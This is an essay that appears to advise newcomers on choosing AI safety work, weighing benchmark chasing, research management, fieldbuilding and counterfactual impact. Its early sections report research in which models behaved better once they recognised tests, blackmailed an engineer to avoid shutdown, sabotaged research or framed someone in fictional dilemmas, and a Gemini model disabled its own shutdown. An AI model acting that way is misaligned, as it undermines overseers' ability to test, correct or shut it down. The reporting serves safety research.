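Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took Anthropic's existing alignment tests, its rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern in its internal activity linked to being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than anything from a sparse autoencoder.

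Leo Gao of OpenAI disagrees, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. A method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning, and future AI will probably be very different from today's models. Gao also argues that researchers pursuing this goal can get feedback on their progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen large components of a model. Gao's team can now explain similarly complex behaviours using about half a dozen much smaller components, with a slightly stricter test of whether the explanation is right. However, the team trains special models that are easier to understand, and hasn't yet explained ordinary models in this way.

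Gao describes a pressure that fits Wentworth's account well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. A researcher who adopts a stricter test may do much better work and still produce a paper that looks no more impressive than the last one, so few people want to write it. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

Critics of DeepMind's change also worried about what happens if everyone chooses research by its likely effect. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the benefits of their theories before devising them. The reply was that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that some researchers sincerely believe such improvements can reduce the risk a lot. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but they expect too many people to do so anyway because researchers enjoy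 it.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, arguing that each side has noticed something important and missed something else. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also works somewhere in the middle, often exploring a strange behaviour for weeks without a fixed task and using measurable tasks mainly to check what it has found. DeepMind's team considers this approach reasonable for people with excellent research taste and early access to new models, but doesn't recommend it to most others.

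The change doesn't look like streetlighting, because the team gave up a score it couldn't interpret and now has to explain why each task matters. But Wentworth's criticism does apply to how the team treats the problem of detecting deception in future models that might reason in numbers instead of words. The team considers this problem extremely important but doesn't think anyone can study it productively yet, and it usually recommends leaving such problems until models have advanced. Waiting may well be sensible, but if every team waits and these models arrive quickly, nobody will have prepared for them.

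### Training on the test

Anthropic has directly measured what can happen when researchers improve a score. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop older Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

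Researchers first tried the obvious solution, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. When that had only a small effect, they used examples in which the AI also explains its values. Later they tried a quite different approach, using conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Amount of data | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
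|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the original test. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looks for many other kinds of bad behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on giving advice did best overall. The training on similar dilemmas had mostly taught the model to pass the original test, but a team that looked only at that test would have thought it had nearly solved the problem.

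Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. This kind of streetlighting does more harm than wasting researchers' time, because once a model has trained on a test, researchers can no longer use that test to detect the wider problem.

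Easy measurements still helped the team because it kept some of them separate from the training. It discovered its mistake with a second measurement that it hadn't trained on. It then found that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate in another experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Wentworth could reply that the audit is as much a case of streetlighting as the dilemmas, because both test models that couldn't overpower anyone, in situations that people invented. Kutasov and colleagues largely agree. They say that their tests can't rule out other harmful behaviour and that the methods may stop working on more capable models. Their results support the claim that, in today's models, good behaviour spreads further when training teaches the reasons for it. It is still unknown whether that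 behaviour would spread to a model that could seize power.

Researchers now have a practical reason to avoid problems whose main attraction is a clear score, because AI can already do this work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It read the literature, proposed methods and trained models, and it improved the benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. But Anthropic still calls it enormously challenging to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. A newcomer would therefore add more by finding out whether a benchmark measures the right thing, or by creating a test for something nobody can measure yet, than by spending a year raising a benchmark score.

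### Signs to look for in one's own work

Researchers can't easily observe their own motives, but they can check what they do. The physics student measures how often a preference for owls gets through her filter. That is an easy number to obtain, and a preference for owls is harmless. Several signs would suggest that she had started to work for the number:

- She gave up on the harder version of her problem within minutes, as Carol did. Alice spent months on hers and could explain what had stopped her.
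- She can't say which assumption makes her version easier, or how she would find out if it was false.
- A perfect score wouldn't make her think that a catastrophe was less likely. If her filter blocked every owl, she would still need a reason to think that it could block a dangerous goal.
- Her results improve on the traits she used to design the filter, but not on others.
- Whenever someone refutes her reason for doing the project, she finds a new reason and the project stays the same.
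- She chose a sophisticated method before trying a simple one. When a Gemini model sometimes disabled its own shutdown, DeepMind's team read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about its instructions. They told it that shutdown came first, and it always complied.
- She keeps extending her deadline. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends at most one extension for a project that still has no convincing test.

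Good researchers will recognise some of these signs in their own work, and a hard problem may need much more than two weeks. The deadline is useful mainly because it forces a decision, ideally in a conversation with someone outside the project.

The student could also keep one test separate, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Before she starts, she could ask another fellow to give a model a trait without telling her what it is. She would develop her filter on owls and other traits she knows about, and try it on the secret one only at the end. If the filter removes the owl trait but misses the secret one, it is too specific to the traits she developed it on.

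## Force multipliers: people who raise what others achieve

The fellow who trains a model with a secret trait improves the physics student's research by giving her a fair test of her filter. A person whose main effect is to increase what other people achieve is called a force multiplier. Many people who run or fund AI safety organisations think the field has too few force multipliers, and that some of its researchers should switch to this kind of work.

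### The roles

Research managers work most closely with the people they help. At MATS, they talk regularly with fellows and mentors, help fellows stay productive and decide what to do next, and make sure fellows and mentors understand each other. Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist who has done this job, found that some fellows wanted to discuss technical details, while others needed help with scheduling or someone to talk to about the strain of the programme.

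People who build training programmes choose the mentors and design the teaching. They influence hundreds of newcomers, though none very closely. Founders start the organisations that later employ those newcomers, and grantmakers decide which organisations can afford to grow. Senior operations staff do administrative work that researchers would otherwise have to do.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, complained on the podcast Into AI Safety that people in the field tend to call all of this "operations". He compares research managers to technical program managers at software companies, who must understand the engineers' code but may rarely write any. Someone who is good at managing research might be bad at managing finances, and vice versa.

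### When managing adds more than research

Suppose a manager helps eight researchers get 15% more done. She adds 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 researchers' worth of work, slightly more than she would by doing average research herself. If she raises their output by only 10%, she adds 0.8, which is less than she would add by doing research. She breaks even when the improvement equals one divided by the number of people she helps.

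| Researchers helped | Added if each does 10% more | Added if each does 15% more | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12.5% |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 8.3% |

Fellows at MATS estimated that research management let them get 18% more done on average. Each manager had about six fellows, so by this estimate a manager added 1.08 fellows' worth of work, about as much as one more fellow would. Daniel Filan, who did this calculation when he was a senior research manager there, thought it plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value. Fellows go through the programme once, so they can only guess how it would have gone without their manager.

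The benefit also varies a lot between people. In the summer of 2023, 49 of 60 fellows used an earlier coaching service at MATS. They valued it at $3,705 on average, but the median was only $750, because a few fellows valued it far more than the rest. A manager's total effect depends on the average, but a manager with only six fellows might not get any of the few who would benefit most.

Economists have measured the effect of managers more directly in other kinds of work. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) used daily records of 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company. Workers changed boss three or four times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses. Replacing one of the worst 10% of bosses with one of the best 10% raised a team's output by about as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. Under an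 assumption the economists considered conservative, the average boss added 1.75 times as much output as the average worker.

These workers handled about ten customer transactions an hour, and their bosses taught and motivated them but mostly didn't assign their tasks. The study is good evidence that managers can make people work faster, but it doesn't show whether a research manager improves research.

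The economists' model also shows why taking on more people may not increase a manager's total effect much. In the model, a boss's total effect on a team of N people is proportional to N^(1−θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0, the boss's time works like a lecture, and doubling the team doubles the total benefit. If θ is 1, it works like private tutoring, and doubling the team halves the help each person gets, so the total stays the same. Research management consists largely of one-to-one conversations, so a manager who adds 1.2 researchers' worth of work with eight people may add little more with sixteen. The last row of the table above is therefore probably too optimistic.

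She also has to make up for the research she would have done herself. If she would have been twice as productive as the average researcher, she has to raise eight people's output by 25%. But Kidd has noticed that many people in such jobs burned out on research or wanted more contact with people. Someone who would have done half as much research as the average has to raise the eight people's output by only 6.25%.

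Grantmakers appear to have much larger multipliers. lukeprog expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $200,000 per researcher, that pays for 150 people for a year. But the grantmaker would deserve credit for all 150 only if nobody else would ever have spent the money well. If colleagues would have spent it only 1% less well, the grantmaker adds 1.5 researchers' worth of work. lukeprog reports that the money would often otherwise wait a year, in which case the figure lies somewhere in between.

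### Bergal's case for capacity-building

Asya Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to increase the number of skilled people working to prevent global catastrophes. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), she compares spending a little time on your own research or policy work with spending it persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. If you succeed, you have nearly doubled your lifetime impact.

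She concludes that many people now joining organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help build capacity-building organisations, and would do more good there. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought those who did should strongly consider it.

Bergal points out that the argument depends on two premises. The work you give up must not be too valuable, and persuading people as talented as you must be feasible. She has no rigorous way to compare the value of direct work and capacity-building, so for the first premise she relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions. Most of her evidence is about the second premise.

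In 2023, her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. They could write anything, and some gave answers like "my partner". 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

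Bergal acknowledges several problems with the survey. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations, which are probably most familiar with the people they helped. A funder was asking about influences that included its own grants, so respondents may have had the programmes it funds in mind. The answers also mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism and many of today's fellowships were small or didn't exist; only six respondents named MATS.

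The survey also left out most people who had encountered the same programmes and gone into something else. If a university group inspired one member and put off three, the survey probably reached only the first. Still, so many respondents named these programmes that the programmes probably made a difference to at least some of them.

The personal stories Bergal collected suggest how large the difference might be. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, went to California expecting to spend three days at a workshop. Someone he met there offered him a teaching job, and he stayed six weeks and then became an intern at Redwood. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker, thinks that friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner, although this also led her to a fellowship. Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have got into AI governance anyway, but much more slowly.

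These differences greatly affect how much research you can credit to persuading someone. If a friend would never otherwise have worked on AI safety, you can count all of their later work, but if you only got them to start six months earlier, you can count six months. And if AI takes over most research in two years and the friend needs one year to train, you add only a year of research even if they would never have joined without you.

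Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, become useful within a year, so she thinks most capacity-building would still be worthwhile if powerful AI arrives very soon.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes a similar case with figures from BlueDot. More than 7,000 people have taken its courses, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's seven staff added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

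The 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the courses would have added ten careers, not many more than the number of staff. The thousand jobs are also hard to reconcile with the 2025 count of about 1,100 people in the field, so BlueDot must be using a broader definition of a safety job, or the count missed many people. 80,000 Hours is a fieldbuilding organisation that Bergal's team funds, so its enthusiasm is less independent than it might appear.

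### The shortage of generalists

IAPS, the policy institute where Banerjee works, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. 80,000 Hours has heard similar stories from other organisations, which are looking for generalists who can manage projects, organise events or recruit staff as needed.

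Training programmes mostly prepare people for research. Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in programmes for other roles, of which there are only about seven. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university groups have also gone into research.

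The estimate doesn't prove a shortage, because a field needs fewer managers than researchers. If each manager supports eight people, 2,000 researchers need 250 managers. Kairos and Constellation were also launching a programme for generalists when they published their figures. Jobs that stay open are better evidence of a shortage, although nobody has counted them across the field.

Lower status may discourage some people from applying. Kidd's operations staff told him that people looked disappointed when they mentioned their job at an AI safety office. Pay is also lower than for technical work, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to move from research into fieldbuilding than back again. But MATS recently hired only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so low status evidently doesn't deter everyone. Kidd thinks the field most lacks people who combine management with technical knowledge,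 and he knows of no good programme that trains them.

### Kidd's argument about founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that researchers and prolific writers get more respect than people who start organisations, and often better pay and access to advisers. He thinks this leads people who would make good founders to do research instead or leave the field. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations, which also discourages founders. He recommends more incubators (programmes that help people start organisations), grants for new organisations, and interviews with founders on popular podcasts.

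Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. He reports that the number of people doing AI safety research is growing by 25% a year, a rate that would make it about six times larger by then. Becoming ten times larger would require growth of 33% a year, and a hundred times larger would require 78%. He thinks training programmes and founders are the main limits on growth.

He admits a conflict of interest, since he runs a field-building organisation, and says he has less evidence than he would like. His growth figures show how far the field is from his target, but not that founders are what it lacks. One critic replied that anyone who only wanted a larger field could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help it recruit, because large organisations can absorb many people. The critic thought that doing so would often be bad for the world, and so argued that growth was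 the wrong goal.

They also disagree about what makes a good founder. Kidd notes that many successful founders, including Shlegeris and Hobbhahn, do a lot of research, and takes this as a sign that the field gives status mainly to researchers. The critic thought the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem while running them. The list of successful founders fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare founders, including those who failed, who had similar support but different research experience.

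There is no systematic data on a shortage of founders. lukeprog calls founders "another bottleneck" for the projects that Coefficient Giving wants to create, such as a trusted scorecard of AI companies, but says that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer, often outside their own networks. A commenter with some experience of incubators doubted that this is efficient, because it is hard to convey a vision and most people with the talent to carry it out are already doing something equally good. If funders published how many searches they had started and how many had failed for lack of a suitable person, outsiders could judge how serious the shortage is.

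### If everyone recruits, nobody does the work

Recruiters and managers are useful only if other people do research or policy work. Suppose 90 people can each do one unit of research. If ten of them manage the other 80 and raise their output by 15%, the total rises from 90 to 92. If ten more become managers, the remaining 70 researchers must each do 31% more than they would without any managers to keep the total at 92. The second group would have to add 16 percentage points, slightly more than the first group's 15, although the first group has probably solved the easiest problems.

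Bergal and Kidd can accept this, because they claim only that the field currently has too few multipliers. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, suggests another solution, which is for researchers to also spend more time on capacity-building, since he thinks the two kinds of work help each other.

The shortage of supervisors is harder to fix. If senior researchers have no time for the juniors who have already finished fellowships, another introductory course will mostly add to the number of people waiting for supervision. A research manager who enables each mentor to take one more fellow would help more, and so would an event that attracts experienced managers from other industries. Bergal's list of promising projects includes programmes for mid-career professionals and retreats for university students, but the retreats would do less for this shortage.

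New recruits also give up other work. A commenter on Bergal's article had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that the field needs many kinds of people, and mentioned two doctors with public health experience who now do exceptional work on AI risk. So such a move can succeed, but Bergal's friend nearly doubles your impact only if the friend's previous career would have achieved nothing. If it would have done half as much good as the AI work, the gain is halved.

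A programme can also spread a poor version of the arguments. Bergal accepts that capacity-building can misrepresent important ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give power to people who do harm. But she expects thoughtful, well-informed organisers to do much more good than harm. 80,000 Hours adds that people usually notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that few seem to give up on AI safety after one bad introduction. It admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey, so nobody knows how many good researchers clumsy workshops have put off.

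MATS has acknowledged that growing the field quickly is risky, but it argues that growth matters more if powerful AI is coming soon, because a small group would then have less time to work through the problems one after another.

### Multiplying in the wrong direction

Suppose seven of a manager's eight researchers have useful projects, each producing one unit of useful work, and the eighth has a useless one. If she makes everyone 15% faster, she adds 7 × 0.15 = 1.05 units. If she persuades the eighth to switch to a useful project, she adds one unit. But if her bad advice moves one of the seven to a useless project, the remaining six produce only 6 × 1.15 = 6.9 units even with the speedup, less than the 7 the group would have produced without her.

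People who build programmes can make this mistake on a much larger scale. Kidd chose mentors for an early MATS round partly from people whose writing had influenced him and partly from people in the same office. When MATS got funding for 60 fellows, he began to worry that this was an arbitrary way to shape the field. He now uses what he calls a "chain of trust", in which about 30 experts help MATS choose mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. This is a sensible form of deference, because no single staff member could judge 275 mentor applications on every subject.

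The chain still passes on any mistake the experts share. Kidd modelled the committee on the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted about grants, so the largest funder and the best-known fellowship at first relied on many of the same opinions. He says MATS no longer consults the funder about which mentors to choose. It also reserves some places for less popular agendas, whose results could show that the experts were wrong.

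Another critic of Kidd's essay thought multiplier effects were "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits often drift from the right problem to an easier, useless one. The critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on hard problems with mentors who worked on easy ones. This is Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting, and it is just as hard to settle. If it were true, each new round of fellows would make the problem worse.

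The critic who had argued with Kidd about growth also claimed that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect and replied that MATS had become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that fellows' coding test scores and mentors' ratings had improved. Neither of them showed how many fellows understand the risk, because the critic relied on personal impressions, and a coding test and a low acceptance rate don't measure that understanding.

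MATS already has better evidence in the research plans that fellows write halfway through the programme. Each plan includes a threat model and a theory of change, and MATS uses it to help decide who gets an extension. MATS could ask outsiders to grade a random sample of these plans with the names removed, then publish the results. Kidd says that MATS has tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but that fellows showed little interest. If the graders found the plans weak, MATS would have a good reason to make some of that teaching compulsory.

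How much multipliers need to understand depends on what they decide for others. Someone can run payroll well without a view on alignment. A research manager needs to notice when a fellow's project no longer relates to its threat model, and a grantmaker or programme builder has to judge which agendas deserve people. They can rely on experts for much of this, but they still have to choose the experts and notice when several are repeating one person's opinion. They probably need to know the core arguments better than a researcher who works on one well-chosen problem, because their mistakes can misdirect many careers.

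The physics student might be in this position sooner than she expects. University groups were the most common influence in Bergal's survey, and MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. If she took over the group that introduced her to AI risk, she would choose its readings and speakers, and newcomers would repeat her version of the arguments to others.

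## Comparing a choice with what would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual impact of a choice is the value of the world with that choice minus the value of the world without it. The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. If the physics student took over the university group, her counterfactual impact might be less than the value of everything its new members went on to do, because someone else might have run the group nearly as well and she could have spent the time on research.

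### Taking a job that someone else wants

Suppose an organisation offers the student a job in which she would produce 10 units of useful work a year and the runner-up would produce 8. Whichever of them doesn't take the job will work somewhere else, where she would produce 4 units a year and he would produce 5.

| | Her work | The runner-up's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | 10 | 5 | 15 |
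| She turns it down | 4 | 8 | 12 |

She adds 3 units by taking the job, although she will see herself produce 10. If she compared her output only with the runner-up's, she would get 2, because that comparison leaves out what each of them could do elsewhere.

How much she adds depends heavily on the runner-up. If he isn't good enough and the job would otherwise stay empty, he produces 5 units elsewhere whether or not she accepts, so she adds 6 units. If losing the job makes him leave AI safety, the field produces 10 units if she accepts and 12 if she declines, so it loses 2 units when she accepts.

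The estimate of 5 units may also be too high or too low. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that a displaced applicant may take a job that would have gone unfilled, in which case all his work there is extra. But he may displace someone else, who displaces a fourth person, and the student can't trace this chain far. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds that he may do work she cares about much less. If she wants to prevent AI takeover and he moves to animal welfare, his 5 units may be worth only 1 to her.

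80,000 Hours used to promote a simpler version of this argument. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations hasn't saved 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would have done most of them. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that the direct impact of taking a job was typically close to zero. It apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), fearing that it had put people off jobs at good organisations. The argument shows only that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, though it can still be large.

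### How close the runner-up is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) used a spreadsheet of randomly drawn imaginary applicants to test the intuition that a job with hundreds of applicants must have an excellent runner-up.

If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, levelling out at about 0.3 standard deviations. But if ability is distributed more like income, with a few people far above the rest, the gap can grow. A larger pool contains more good runners-up, which narrows the gap, but it is also more likely to contain one exceptional person, which widens it. In this model the second effect is larger.

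Nobody knows which distribution fits AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours suspected that the best people stand out most in difficult, creative work such as research, but was very unsure. The gaps shrank when the model included the mistakes employers make in judging applicants, because the person who looked best was sometimes just lucky in the assessment.

The gap is much smaller when an employer hires many people at once. In the income-like model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. So if the student narrowly gets into a large fellowship, somebody almost as good has probably just missed out. If an organisation has searched for a year and she is the first person it wants to hire, she is much harder to replace. She can find out a lot by asking the employer what it would do if she said no.

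### What MATS's alumni think would have happened

Fellowships have the same problem when they try to measure their own effect. In a 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes to compare what they had done with what they would have done without MATS. 72 people, or 46%, replied to the survey.

| What alumni said about their publications | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS | 78% |
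| Came out more than six months sooner | 10% |
| Came out one to six months sooner | 14% |
| Were of much higher quality | 8% |

The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, so even a publication that wouldn't have existed otherwise may not be a large gain.

Just over half of the survey respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Only 8% of them thought that MATS hadn't contributed. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. If so, this one case could be worth more than most of the publications together.

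A few people mentioned downsides. One would have spent more time learning to code, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. A third said that MATS had probably led them into technical research, but was less than 70% sure that this was good.

Fellows from the winter of 2023–24 also told MATS what they might have done instead, and could give several answers. Of these fellows, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a non-alignment job at a technology company. MATS can take much more credit for the second group's safety research than for the first's.

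People don't know very well what they would have done otherwise, and satisfied alumni are more likely to reply to surveys. MATS says a later survey, from 2025, shows the most the programme is likely to have achieved. Studies of public research funding have a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* reports that they rarely, if ever, rigorously estimate what would have happened without the money.

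MATS could get better evidence by tracking the people on its waiting lists. Each stream ranks its applicants, so the last person to get an offer and the first to miss one should be fairly similar. If both were doing equally good safety research two years later, MATS would have made little difference to people near the cut-off, whereas it would have made a large difference if the waitlisted people had mostly left the field.

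Even a perfect study of this kind would answer a donor's question better than an applicant's. A donor who pays for one more place adds everything the extra fellow gains from it. But if an applicant turns down an existing place, someone from the waiting list gets it and gains something too, so she should count only how much more she would gain than that person.

### Research that would arrive anyway

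A researcher may also not know that someone else would have made the same discovery later, in which case the researcher's contribution is the value of having it sooner. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this case to separate how much an idea influenced later work from how much its discoverer added. Oxygen transformed chemistry, but without Scheele, chemists would have waited only about two more years for it.

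Some discoveries save much more time. The example in the same post is Richard Montague, who used tools from logic to study meaning in language. Hardly anyone else was likely to bring those tools into linguistics, so without him that might have taken a long time.

Commenters on the post raised two objections. The first was that Priestley's work wasn't wasted, because two groups that make the same discovery both understand it well and may take it in different directions. The second was that an idea's total impact usually matters more, and that the comparison teaches little beyond "work in neglected areas". But someone choosing a project needs that lesson and can't learn it from an idea's total impact.

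John Wentworth's *Leading The Parade* (2024) gives a less flattering picture of researchers who are slightly ahead of everyone else, comparing them to someone at the front of a parade. He predicts, though he admits he hasn't tested it, that if the leader wandered down a side alley, the marchers would be confused for a moment and then continue along the planned route.

A simultaneous discovery shows that neither discoverer was essential, but it is little evidence of how many other people could have made it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, but a commenter on *Leading The Parade* doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have done so. Without both of them, calculus might have come decades later.

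In AI safety, the value of saving time depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose the student's filter could prevent a catastrophe and would be ready six months before anyone else's. Her head start matters only if a dangerous model appears during those six months, because after that another team's filter would work just as well. If the model is equally likely to appear in any month of the next five years, the chance of that is 6 in 60, so she should credit herself with about 10% of the filter's value. This calculation leaves out the possibility that she also frees the other team to work on the next problem.

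### Work that companies would do for money

AI companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work. If a company's coding agent deletes users' files, the company loses customers, so it will pay people to fix the problem. A researcher outside the company who works on the same problem may get it fixed only a few weeks sooner.

The student can therefore ask whether a company would lose money this year if nobody solved her problem. If a model started insulting customers, they would notice, and the company would look for a filter to stop it. But a secret loyalty could go unnoticed by customers if it had no effect until someone used it to seize power. A company also has less reason to pay for research that helps its competitors as much as itself, such as a general theory of how traits spread.

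A company with a commercial reason to solve a problem may still not solve it well or in time. It might stop once the product is good enough to sell, or start only after an accident. It might also keep its method secret, and then a public version could still help every other developer. If the student expects companies to solve her problem, she should estimate when they would do it and how well, instead of assuming that her own work is worthless.

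### Research that AI could soon do

Until recently, the student mainly had to consider whether other people would reach her result first. Now she also has to consider AI research agents. Suppose she could answer a question by the end of 2027, and other people would answer it by the end of 2030. Her work would bring the answer three years sooner. That gain would shrink to six months if AI agents could answer the question by the middle of 2028, and to nothing if they could answer it by the middle of 2027.

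Mathematicians could lose work in the same way if, for example, a company gave a model 1,000 open problems and the model solved 100 of them in a day.

A 10% success rate is more significant than it may sound, because a mathematician may spend months on one problem, while the model can try the whole list. Someone who had just started on a random problem from the list would have a 10% chance of finding it solved the next day, and a later model would presumably solve more of them.

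Unlike most safety problems, such problems have already been stated precisely, and a mathematician or a computer program can check a proof. A newcomer who chooses a well-posed formal question in AI safety should therefore expect competition from AI. She faces the same competition on a problem with a clear benchmark score, like the ten alignment failures that Claude reduced on its own.

The question "Could a dangerous goal get through this filter?" is different because nobody has defined a dangerous goal precisely enough for an agent to prove anything about it or check whether it has succeeded. If the student finds a good definition, agents might answer the question within days, and without her they might not have started for years. She would then contribute more by defining the problem than she could have by solving it herself.

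This advantage may not last. In TasteVal, models already choose experiments more efficiently than experts, and they may learn to pose good questions too.

Agents also work only on what someone pays them to do. If AI companies spend nearly all their computing power on making models more capable, a safety question that agents could answer may go unanswered. The right baseline is what agents will do, which depends on budgets as well as ability.

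Some results are also useful only if they come before AI takes over research. If developers plan to let AI do most alignment work in 2028, they need a way to check that work by then. They can't safely leave the AI to develop this method, because they would have to trust its work before they could check it. Someone who makes such checks possible a few months sooner might add much more than someone who saves years on a question that can wait.

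### Twenty people and two agendas

The baseline also depends on what everyone else is working on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed why in a model of how scientists divide their work.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. One method uses X-rays, and the other uses guesswork and models built from toy parts. Everyone agrees that any individual has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. Only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists, Kitcher writes, "are still working on the problem".

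Suppose twenty researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B. If all twenty work on A, it has a 60% chance of success. If ten work on each, A has a 50% chance and B has a 30% chance. Assuming that the two succeed or fail independently, both fail 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the time. Moving half the researchers to the less promising agenda therefore raises the chance that at least one agenda succeeds from 60% to 65%.

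This happens because each extra person on an agenda adds less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's formulas, *n* people give an agenda a probability of success of

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the highest probability the agenda could reach with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly it benefits from more people. The numbers above fit this formula if *p* is 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B, and *k* is about 0.16 for both. It then gives the results of other divisions:

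| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 19 | 1 | 59.6% | 5.6% | 61.8% |
| 13 | 7 | 54.8% | 25.3% | 66.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 36% | 36% |

If the student is the twentieth person to choose and the others are all on A, joining them raises the group's chance by less than half a percentage point, while working on B alone raises it by more than two points. She can therefore do more good on B even if she agrees with everyone else that A is better.

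The best division in this example is 13 people on A and 7 on B, so she shouldn't always pick the neglected agenda. If seven people already work on B, the next person should join A.

Selfish scientists may come close to this division without trying. Kitcher imagines that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all twenty work on A, each has a 60% ÷ 20 = 3% chance of the prize, while someone who moves to B alone has a 5.6% chance. People keep moving until there are 14 on A and 6 on B, which gives the group almost the best possible chance of finding the answer.

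AI safety researchers face this incentive only weakly, if at all, and often gain more by joining the crowd.

An agenda may also need several people before it has much chance of success. Under another of Kitcher's formulas, B could still have a 30% chance with ten people but only 0.8% with one. If the student moved to B alone, she would lower the group's chance from 60% to 59.9%. If a mentor moved with four fellows, B would have a 15% chance and the group's chance would rise to about 63%. Kitcher concludes that it can help if the head of a laboratory can move a whole team at once. In AI safety, a funder could do the same by paying for five people on a neglected agenda instead of one.

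### Where Kitcher's model can go wrong

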